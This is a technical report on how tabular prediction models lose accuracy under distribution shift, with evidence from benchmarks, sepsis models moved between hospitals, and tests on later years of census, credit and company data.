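| UCI Adult | Men → women | 82.0% | 91.4% | 91.2% |

The small average gain comes entirely from the forest cover dataset, where both models were nearly useless on the target data. The gap between source and target accuracy there was 16 points smaller for the Drift-Resilient model, mostly because its source accuracy was 13 points lower.

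These results show that training a model on one kind of shift doesn't protect it against others. They don't refute Helli and colleagues, whose model is designed for gradual change over time. Only the bank data is split by date, and that split spans the sudden collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of changes. Half of its pretraining tables combine up to four related environments, which can differ by label shift, X shift or changes to the mechanisms behind the features. The model ranked first on average in all eleven of the paper's benchmark suites. However, each environment contributes both support and query rows, so pretraining covers finding patterns in mixed data but not predicting for an environment that is missing from the support rows.

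#### Robust adaptation between three states

Another option is to adapt an existing model with a robust objective. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* does this for TabPFN, using data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The table gives average scores for the worst-performing group.

| Model | Same state | Another state |
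|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| First adapted version | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Second adapted version | 77.2 | 76.9 |

The first version helped the worst group about equally in the same state and in another state, so the difference in score between the two settings stayed about the same. But when the source was Massachusetts, it lowered the worst group's score by 6.1 points in Massachusetts and 5.4 in Michigan. The second version nearly removed the difference between the two settings. This is more encouraging than the earlier results for DRO, but it is based on only three transfers.

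### A warning without target labels

Since adaptation can fail, *When to Trust a PFN* proposes a warning test called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which needs no outcomes from the target. The developer sets aside some labelled source rows, called the anchor, and collects a batch of new, unlabelled rows. The developer then briefly trains only the last layers of the network to predict the anchor's true labels and to make predictions for the batch that differ from the network's original ones.

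If the batch comes from the source, the two aims conflict because similar rows need opposite treatment, so the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can change its predictions there with less effect on the anchor, and the anchor error falls. The developer repeats the procedure on 50 batches known to come from the source. CALD raises an alarm when a new batch's anchor error is lower than about 95% of the anchor errors from those 50 batches.

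The next table shows how often this happened on the seven ordinary tables. The shift gaps are for TabPFN.

| Dataset | Shift gap (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
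| UCI Adult | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |

CALD detected the largest loss every time, but it also raised alarms for nearly every readmission batch, where accuracy had improved. The researchers count any loss below 4.8 points as harmless, so they also treat the bank alarms as false. That threshold is very cautious. The bank loss is more than three standard errors from zero, with about 1,280 rows on each side, and a bank might well want to know about it.

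A much simpler test, based only on the model's confidence in its predictions, did almost as well on these tables. It detected the heart disease shift 74% of the time and raised no alarm on 34% of batches from the five datasets classed as harmless, compared with 42% for CALD with TabPFN and 44% with TabICL. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of a paper that AI agents wrote on the same problem. The agents found that using a PFN's internals to detect X shift did no better than methods that work with any model.

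Adding a confidence check to CALD reduced its false alarms. With TabPFN and one fixed training setting, the share of batches on which the test correctly raised no alarm rose from 0% to 100% for readmission and from 0% to 62% for credit default. The check relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, so it could suppress a true alarm if the model is overconfident.

Neither version can detect a pure Y|X shift, because neither uses target outcomes. In the label-permutation test described at the start of this report, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets CALD's ability to tell shifted from unshifted batches stayed within 0.03 of its level without a shift. The agents' paper also concluded that such shifts can't be detected.

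Most real transfers also involve some X shift, which can trigger an alarm. But in a case like California to Puerto Rico, the X shift would trigger the alarm even though Y|X shift causes most of the loss.

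## Evidence from models moved between hospitals

TableShift's health tasks hold out types of patient instead of hospitals, and WhyShift has no hospital records. The best evidence on moving a model to another hospital therefore comes from medical research. Some researchers have compared the predictions of a model already in use with patients' outcomes. Others have trained models on records from one or more hospitals and tested them on records from another.

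### What differs between hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined intensive care records from four databases in the United States and Europe. In the Amsterdam database, 72% of stays were surgical. In eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals, 19% were. Hospitals also differ in how they test, treat and record the patients they have:

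| What differs | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | More surgical patients | X shift, if the table records the relevant differences |
| Measurement habits | A blood test for everyone, or only for suspected sepsis | X shift and often Y\|X shift |
| Treatment | Earlier antibiotics for patients with the same readings | Y\|X shift |
| Coding | Different billing codes for the same illness | Y\|X shift if codes are features, changed label definition if they define the outcome |
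| Outcome definition | Different criteria for sepsis | Changed label definition |

Differences in when hospitals order a test are easy to overlook because the column looks the same in both hospitals' data. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis, and one hospital orders a lactate test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of everyone else. A tested patient there has sepsis with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. At a hospital that tests everyone, the probability is 5%, so a model that has learned to treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis will raise far too many alarms. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe this risk for models that learn a local routine for suspected infections instead of the biology of sepsis.

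A changed label definition would count as a Y|X shift in a decomposition such as DISDE, because patients with the same features get different labels. This kind of shift needs its own name because the patients and their care may be identical, and no new column or treatment data would explain the difference.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Most hospital studies report ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it. A model moved to a new hospital can still rank patients well but lose its calibration, or the reverse.

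Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 20% risk of death and 800 patients a 1% risk. In the hospital where it was trained, these figures are correct and 48 patients die. In a second hospital with the same mix of patients, the true risks are 10% and 0.5%, and 24 die. Every predicted risk is twice the true risk, but ROC-AUC hardly changes, from 0.83 to 0.82, because the model still ranks the higher-risk group above the other. If doctors give a risky treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will treat 200 patients whose true risk is only 10%. Halving every prediction would correct the risks without changing the ranking, but the second hospital needs data on its own patients' outcomes to discover that this correction is needed.

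### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model updated each score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

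The Epic sepsis model's ROC-AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It also added little to what clinicians already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

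Epic disputed the study and objected to the alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the ROC-AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

However, the difference from Epic's figures is not a shift gap as defined in this report, because the two evaluations used different outcomes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the research team, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and dropped scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its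 definition is not the clinically meaningful one.

The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. A high score after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate, but it comes too late to serve as an early warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

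#### How much the definition and the patients can matter

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the label. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after training it on earlier patients there. They then compared one set of scores with three definitions of sepsis:

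| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The features and predictions are identical in all three rows, so the nine-point range comes entirely from the label. The model even scored higher on SEP-1 than on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. Label differences could also explain part of the 13-to-20-point gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but subtracting nine points from that gap would not be valid, because the model version and the definitions were different.

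The choice of patients had an even larger effect. Under Sepsis-3, ROC-AUC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below a very ill patient. Excluding them from a validation would make ROC-AUC much lower even if the model estimated every patient's risk equally well, which is a pure X shift.

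Such differences may help explain why results for the first version vary so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with ROC-AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

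### A second version, tuned at each hospital

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, replaced penalized logistic regression with boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They used the Sepsis-3 definition in every system and set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of cases.

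| Health system | Sepsis rate | ROC-AUC | Threshold score | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of boosted trees, because Epic also changed other parts of the method and the hospitals supplied local data. The study also can't show how much performance an untuned model would have lost, since no site used one.

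At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, so if the hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more septic patients. A hospital therefore has to choose its own threshold even after it has tuned the model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that patient mix explains part of the variation in ROC-AUC. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, and these cases are usually easier to predict than infections acquired during a long stay. Measurement habits also affected which patients were counted, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's.

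Using the model could also have changed the labels. Sepsis-3 requires a body fluid culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so a large effect is unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

### Moving models between intensive care databases

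Studies of past records can remove some of these complications, because researchers can apply the same definitions and units to every hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues did this for 311,400 stays in eICU, MIMIC-IV (from a Boston hospital), HiRID (from Switzerland) and AmsterdamUMCdb. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

ROC-AUC usually fell when a model was tested on a different database from the one it was trained on. The largest drop, about 0.2, was for a kidney injury model trained on data from Amsterdam and tested on eICU. Models trained on either US database tended to transfer better, especially to the other US database.

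A small fall in performance did not always mean that a model was a good choice for the new hospital. A sepsis model trained on eICU had a higher ROC-AUC on MIMIC (0.769) than on eICU (0.749), but a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 on the same test. As with relative regret, the comparison with a local model measures a loss that the shift gap does not. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting a local model's performance whenever there is enough data to train one.

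Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, found a similar loss in 156,309 admissions from five databases. On the four databases with nearly the same variables, average ROC-AUC was 0.847 within a database and 0.761 on an unseen one. At a threshold that caught 80% of septic patients, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 39% to 29%, and the typical warning time before onset fell from 3.7 hours to 1.75.

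Moor and colleagues left antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure out of the features so that the model couldn't rely on signs that clinicians had already started treatment. They could not make the labels fully uniform, because Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection from antibiotics and a fluid sample, and some databases lacked usable sampling records. For those databases, they used repeated antibiotics instead. When they applied both rules to an earlier version of MIMIC, only 69% of the suspected infections found by at least one rule were found by both. Some of the loss in performance between databases may therefore come from differences in the labels.

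#### More training hospitals

Training on several databases reduced the loss in performance. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on three databases and tested on the fourth, and the pooled model usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single source. This helps because a developer without outcome data from the new hospital can't know which single source would be best. Moor and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a separate model on each database and using the highest score for each patient. Retraining one model on the pooled data did no better.

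Pooling did not solve the calibration problem, as the pooled models often overestimated risk at the unseen hospital. Death rates among the included patients ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam, so a model can rank patients well and still learn an average risk that is wrong for the next hospital.

Losses were smaller within the United States. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained logistic regressions on each of the ten largest hospitals in their eICU sample and tested them on the others:

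| Transfer | Median change in ROC-AUC | Middle half of transfers | Median calibration slope at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between hospitals | −0.018 | −0.065 to +0.032 | 0.85 |
| Between regions | −0.001 | −0.017 to +0.016 | 0.97 |

The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly. A value below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The slope fell by a median of only 0.074 when models moved to another hospital, so part of the shortfall below 1 was probably there before the move.

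The regional models look far more robust, but Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara used 5,000 stays for each region and only 1,631 for each hospital, and a larger sample alone reduces overfitting. The median also doesn't show that some transfers went badly. Models from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087 at other hospitals, so a large hospital isn't automatically a good source.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that a collection as varied as eICU nearly always contains a hospital similar to the one held out. TableShift's training regions may likewise include one similar to the held-out region. This variety would not help with a hospital whose patients or practices are unlike any in the collection, and all four databases come from Western countries.

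#### Domain generalization against pooled training

Rockenschaub and colleagues also compared ordinary training on the pooled data (ERM) with five methods designed for unseen domains. Two were not among the methods described earlier. Fishr makes the gradients of the loss vary in similar ways across domains, and MLDG rehearses the move to a new domain during training. Averaging the published results over the four held-out databases gives these ROC-AUCs:

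| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| Group DRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| VReX | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |

On average, Group DRO performs as well as ERM, and the other methods perform worse. Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of the twelve tests and never significantly worse, but Rockenschaub and colleagues used a lenient 10% significance threshold and made many comparisons.

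VReX produced the largest single gain, raising ROC-AUC for kidney injury on the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754. On eICU, the same method lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer without outcomes from the new hospital could not tell which result to expect. Three training databases may also be too few for methods that search for stable relations.

TableShift and WhyShift compared methods mainly by accuracy. In this experiment, robust objectives did not consistently improve how well models ranked patients either. Every model in the table is a neural network, so the experiment provides no evidence about boosted trees.

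### Later years in the same hospital

A hospital also changes over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) divided the patients in MIMIC-IV into four periods from 2008 to 2019. They trained neural networks on the first period to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the start of mechanical ventilation, and compared them with models trained on each later period. The largest deficit was for sepsis in 2017–2019, where the old model's ROC-AUC was 0.090 lower than that of the model trained on those years.

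To make the loss easier to interpret, they worked out what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Missed cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with DANN | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
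| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Without an update, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its developers expected. Training on data up to 2016 recovers some of the loss. The version of DANN in the table also used 1,500 unlabelled patients from the target years, but it performed almost the same as ordinary training on the same labelled data. None of the other methods, including IRM, CORAL and group DRO, was clearly better than ordinary training.

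The model trained on the target years misses one more case than the 2008–2016 model but raises six fewer false alarms. Because the threshold is fixed at 10%, these counts depend on the overall level of the predicted risks as well as on their ranking.

#### A model pretrained on health records

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports more encouraging results for pretraining. Unlike TabPFN, the network in this study learned from real records of Stanford patients. It treated each patient's history as a sequence of days and learned to predict the next day's medical codes, such as those for diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. The researchers then froze the network and trained a logistic regression on its summary of each patient. They compared this with a logistic regression trained on a conventional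 table showing which codes appeared in which period.

Both models were trained on patients admitted in 2009–2012. By 2017–2021, ROC-AUC for predicting a transfer to intensive care had fallen by 3.3% with pretraining and by 8.0% without it. For long stays, the average falls over the later years were 1.3% with pretraining and 4.5% without it. For readmission, the fall was larger with pretraining (7.3%) than without it (4.4%). Pretraining also sometimes made calibration worse. Replacing logistic regression with LightGBM gave similar results, so the advantage of pretraining wasn't only over a weak linear model.

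This is evidence for pretraining on a hospital's own patients when the concern is change over time. It does not test moving a model to another hospital, where clinicians may use the same codes differently.

In both studies by Guo's group, predictions of death worsened less than predictions of long stays. Discharge depends on hospital policy and staffing as well as on the patient's condition, so changes in practice could explain the difference. But Guo, Pfohl and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Predictions of mechanical ventilation also worsened fairly little, even though ventilation depends on a clinical decision too.

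### Causes that remain mixed together

We cannot tell from a lower ROC-AUC at a new hospital whether the patients, their care or the labels changed. The Michigan study's data differed from Epic's development data in all three and covered a different period, since Epic had used records from 2013 to 2015. We cannot work out from the published figures how much of the loss each difference caused.

Studies that decompose shifts in hospital data have so far dealt with easier cases. Feng and colleagues found that a readmission model lost accuracy mainly because of X shift, but the move was from general patients to heart failure patients within one hospital. The two groups shared laboratories, record systems and many clinicians, which removes several likely sources of Y|X shift. Zhang and colleagues studied a move between hospitals in different regions, but they created part of the shift themselves.

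WhyShift's finding that Y|X shift causes most large losses between US states therefore has no direct counterpart for hospitals. Differences in testing and treatment make Y|X shift plausible between hospitals, and the results for Epic's second version suggest that patient mix also matters a great deal. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to use the same outcome definition at both hospitals, hide the scores from clinicians, and run a decomposition such as DISDE on individual patient records.

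## Tests on later years of census, credit and company data

Many organizations train a model on data from one market and use it later in the same market. Like the hospital models that got worse over a decade, such a model faces a different kind of shift from one moved to another state. Change over time is often gradual, so next month's data usually resembles last month's more than data from five years ago. Some changes repeat weekly or seasonally. If the rows are dated, a developer can see how the data has changed so far and build a test that imitates the next change.

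### How random splitting leaks the future

Suppose an online shop handles 1,000 payments a month, 100 of them fraudulent. Each month the fraudsters send all their payments through one account and then abandon it. The table has a column for the account used in each payment.

A developer who shuffles a year of payments and holds out a random tenth will train on about 90 of each month's 100 frauds. The model learns the twelve accounts and catches almost every fraud in the held-out rows, so its accuracy is close to 100%. If the developer instead trains on January to November and tests on December, the training data doesn't include December's account. The model catches none of the 100 frauds, and its accuracy is 90%, the same as for a rule that labels every payment legitimate. The shop should expect the second result, because it will use the model on payments made after those in the training data.

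A random split is sometimes the right choice. *Beyond IID* contrasts a team that blocks new fraudulent payments with one that investigates old ones. The investigators' unchecked payments come from the same months as their training rows, so a random split suits them and a time split would make the model look worse than it is.

Researchers have often split datasets at random even when the data may change over time. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025), in *TabReD*, examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks. They found 53 in which the data probably changed over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. Another 11 had leaks caused by preparation errors, near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits.

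### Census income from 2014 to 2018

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on the national income task for 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, and also fell on most of the other folktables tasks. But the difference between White and Black people in how often the model predicted a high income stayed almost constant, both for ordinary models and for models that the researchers had corrected to reduce it.

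The steadiness of this measure, demographic parity, is weak evidence about Y|X shift, because a fixed model's predictions can change only if the features do. Ding and colleagues also tested equality of opportunity, which compares the shares of actual high earners that the model identifies in each group. This measure was steady too, and it is better evidence because it depends on outcomes. However, it would also stay steady if the model got worse at the same rate for both groups.

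The fixed income threshold may explain part of the lost accuracy. It stayed at 50,000 dollars while wages rose, so a worker with the same age, schooling, job and hours was probably more likely to earn above it in 2018 than in 2014. That would be a Y|X shift caused by how the outcome is defined. Ding and colleagues did not test this, but repeating the comparison with a threshold that rises with median income would show how much of the loss remains.

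### TabReD's eight datasets

Rubachev and Kartashev's team built TabReD to test models on later data in conditions closer to those in industry. Four datasets come from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and four from systems in use at a large technology company. The tables are wide, with a median of 261 columns, because engineers have added many computed ones, such as a restaurant's past cooking times.

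The researchers split every dataset by date into training, validation and test periods. The table shows results for XGBoost, a plain neural network and TabR, a retrieval model that bases each prediction on the outcomes of similar training rows. Scores for the first three tasks and their average are ROC-AUC, where higher is better. In the other five tasks, the models predict a number, and the scores are root mean squared errors, where lower is better.

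| Task | Rows available | Columns | XGBoost | Plain network | TabR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 1.5 million | 696 | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Customer buys home insurance | 260,000 | 299 | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Customer redeems an offer | 160,000 | 119 | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.594 |
| *Average of these three* | | | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.798 |
| Moscow house price | 28,000 | 392 | 0.242 | 0.251 | 0.282 |
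| Restaurant cooking time | 12.8 million | 192 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.483 |
| Grocery delivery time | 17.0 million | 223 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| Car journey time | 13.6 million | 986 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| Air temperature | 16.9 million | 103 | 1.467 | 1.547 | 1.467 |

The plain network matched XGBoost on the three-task average only because it did better on the offers task, where no method was far above chance. Over all eight tasks, the best average rank (2.4) came from an ensemble of neural networks improved with PLR, which expands each numerical column into several learned components. XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, LightGBM 3.1, CatBoost 3.4 and TabR 6.0.

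#### What changes under a random split

The researchers shuffled the same data and repeated the comparison for some methods to see how much the time split mattered. The table shows each method's average improvement over the plain network.

| Method | Random split | Time split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Network with PLR | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| Ensemble of networks with PLR | +0.96% | +1.28% |
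| TabR | +0.60% | −2.78% |

XGBoost is clearly the best of the four under a random split, but under a time split it loses more than half its lead over the plain network and falls behind the ensemble. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to change over time, or may benefit more from leaks in shuffled data. Either way, a random split overstates trees' advantage on later data.

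TabR relies on similar training rows, and a random split supplies rows from the same days as the test rows. However, most of the change in its results comes from the temperature task. When the researchers kept the time split but reduced each table to its 20 most important columns, TabR beat the plain network by 1.09%. Irrelevant columns may also make it harder for TabR to find rows that are similar in ways that matter for the prediction.

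Two methods meant to handle shift did no better overall than the plain network: CORAL, with time periods as its domains, and a method that retrains part of the network on the latest training rows.

### Loans in a changing economy

A lender's own decisions can change the data in its credit records. If it raises the minimum income it requires of borrowers, and the table includes income, the result is an X shift. A rule based on information not in the table can cause a Y|X shift.

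Suppose a group of loan applicants look identical in the table, but 80% have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while 20% have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. If the lender accepts them all, 10% default. If it starts phoning employers and rejects everyone with an insecure job, the default rate among accepted borrowers falls to 5%, although no borrower has become more reliable. If a recession then doubles the risk for people with secure jobs, the rate returns to 10%, and a lender that compared only the first and last default rates would miss both changes.

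TabReD's loan data comes from the lender Home Credit and includes records from credit bureaus and tax registries. Its validation and test periods fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. XGBoost ranked borrowers best (see the table of scores), while a linear model scored only 0.817. The error rate of an ensemble of plain neural networks seemed to fall during 2020. Rubachev and colleagues point out that outcomes can become easier to predict even while a model does worse than one trained on the new period would. When defaults are rare, the error rate largely follows the default rate. Payment holidays or stricter lending could have lowered the default rate in 2020, but Rubachev and colleagues don't look for a cause.

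In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used a longer series, covering 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, of which 20% ended in default. They trained XGBoost on loans from before 2010, then compared ways of maintaining the model from 2010 to 2018.

| Maintenance | Average ROC-AUC | Average calibration error |
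|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain once, recalibrate twice | 0.641 | 0.032 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |

Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how borrowers are ranked, so it cannot improve ROC-AUC much. Retraining once improved ROC-AUC about 60% as much as retraining every year. However, Rahman and Tabassum used data from the test years to choose the rule for when to retrain.

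The benefit of retraining is also uncertain. The retrained models were trained on newer loans than the original, but also on a different number of loans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recency. It also seems to leak future information into training. The model for 2015 is trained on the outcomes of loans issued in 2014, but some of those borrowers may not have defaulted until 2016. A real lender would have had to wait for those outcomes or train on older loans.

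### Which rows to train on and which to hold back

A developer also has to split the rows from before the test period into a training set and a validation set, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. TabReD puts the latest rows in the validation set. With pre-test data from January to October, for example, a developer would train on January to August and validate on September and October. This imitates the real task of predicting later data, but the model never learns from the two most recent months.

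Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested other ways of splitting TabReD's earlier data into training and validation sets. They kept the same test period, so none of their splits put test-period data into training. Choosing validation rows at random from the earlier data improved performance by an average of 2.17% over TabReD's split. It also made the results much less stable, raising the standard deviation by an average of 154%.

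Experiments with three neural networks suggest why TabReD's split does worse. Removing the delay between the training and test periods improved performance by 1.62%. Making the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test added 0.59%. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the latest rows (March to October in the example) and validating on the oldest (January and February). This split improved performance by 2.18% on average, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%.

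Boosted trees benefited as well. With the new split, CatBoost had the best average rank of eleven methods (2.1), and XGBoost came second (3.4). ModernNCA, another retrieval model, ranked fifth, but TabR remained ninth. TabReD's original split therefore explains some, but not all, of the retrieval models' weak results. Cai and Ye developed their split on the same eight datasets, so the gain on new data could be smaller.

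They also tried giving networks the date. Splitting it into year, month, day and time made performance slightly worse on average, while a learned representation of daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles improved it by 0.54%. Their later paper, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), addresses columns whose meaning changes over time. For example, a salary that was high ten years ago may be ordinary now. The network learns to shift, rescale and reshape each column according to the date, so that it can treat a high salary in one year like a high salary in another.

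### Recent rows or more rows

Adding older rows reduces random error, but those rows may reflect conditions that have since changed. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of borrower now default, and a lender has 100 recent loans to such people. An estimate from those loans alone is typically off by 4 points. The lender also has 10,000 old loans, from a time when the rate was 22%. Pooling all the loans gives an estimate that is typically off by 2 points, so the old loans help. If the old rate had been 25%, the pooled estimate would be off by 5 points, and the lender should leave the old loans out. If the lender had 1,000 recent loans, an estimate from those alone would typically be off by only 1.3 points, so adding even the old loans from the 22% period would make the estimate worse.

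Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, studied this trade-off with up to about ten million training rows. They used four TabReD tasks and data on financial markets, flight delays, bank fraud and search results. All but the search task split training and test data by time. More rows improved predictions for the test period on most tasks, and boosted trees and neural networks gained at similar rates. On the market data, the gains largely stopped at around a million rows.

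The choice of validation data also mattered more with more training rows. The researchers kept the training rows fixed and chose settings using validation rows from either the training period or a later one. The choice made little difference on small training sets. From about a million rows, networks with settings chosen on training-period data could keep improving on that period while getting worse on the test period. This effect was clearest for temperature, flight delays and cooking time, and LightGBM was less affected.

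This is consistent with Cai and Ye's success with random validation, because their random split also moved recent rows into training and they used TabReD's smaller samples.

#### When old rows do harm

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko then deliberately chose less suitable training data. To predict flight delays in 2024, they trained only on flights from March to December 2020, when the pandemic disrupted air travel. They trained only on late spring data to predict temperatures in July, and only on the oldest quarter of the data to predict cooking times around New Year.

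With this data, adding more training rows could make the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 worse. Giving it between 5,000 and 40,000 labelled rows from the later validation period improved its predictions but did not stop the decline. A plain network, which used those later rows only to choose settings and a stopping point, was more stable and generally improved as the training set grew. The difference is probably because a prior-fitted network such as TabPFN-3.5 treats all its example rows as coming from one process, so many old rows can outweigh a few new ones.

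The temperature task also shows that the latest rows aren't always the most relevant. Another million rows from late spring contain no summer weather, and rows from the previous July might be more useful.

#### Current foundation models on later data

In *Beyond IID*, foundation models trailed tuned boosted trees and neural networks on tasks with later test data. But 57% of those tasks had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the researchers controlled for table size, the time split no longer had a significant effect on this gap.

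*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its newer model ranks first on the same benchmark overall, and first in every category for tables with fewer than 100,000 rows. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko found that this model also gained more consistently from large training sets than TabPFN-3 or TabICLv2, though they did not compare foundation models directly with boosted trees. These results make a current foundation model a serious alternative to boosted trees for later data, at least on small and medium tables.

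### Whether time mainly changes X

WhyShift attributes its losses over time mainly to X shift, but that evidence comes from a single task, public health insurance in two states, and is too narrow to support a general rule. The fixed income threshold and the lender's telephone checks show how Y|X can change over time even when people behave as before. A recession or a pandemic can change Y|X more directly.

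The other studies don't settle the question. TabReD's researchers found that both the important features and the outcomes differed more between training and test data under a time split than under a random one, but they did not separate X shift from Y|X shift. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026), which covers databases of linked tables, found that performance generally declined over time and interpreted this as concept drift. A decline alone isn't enough to establish concept drift, because X shift can also cause performance to fall.

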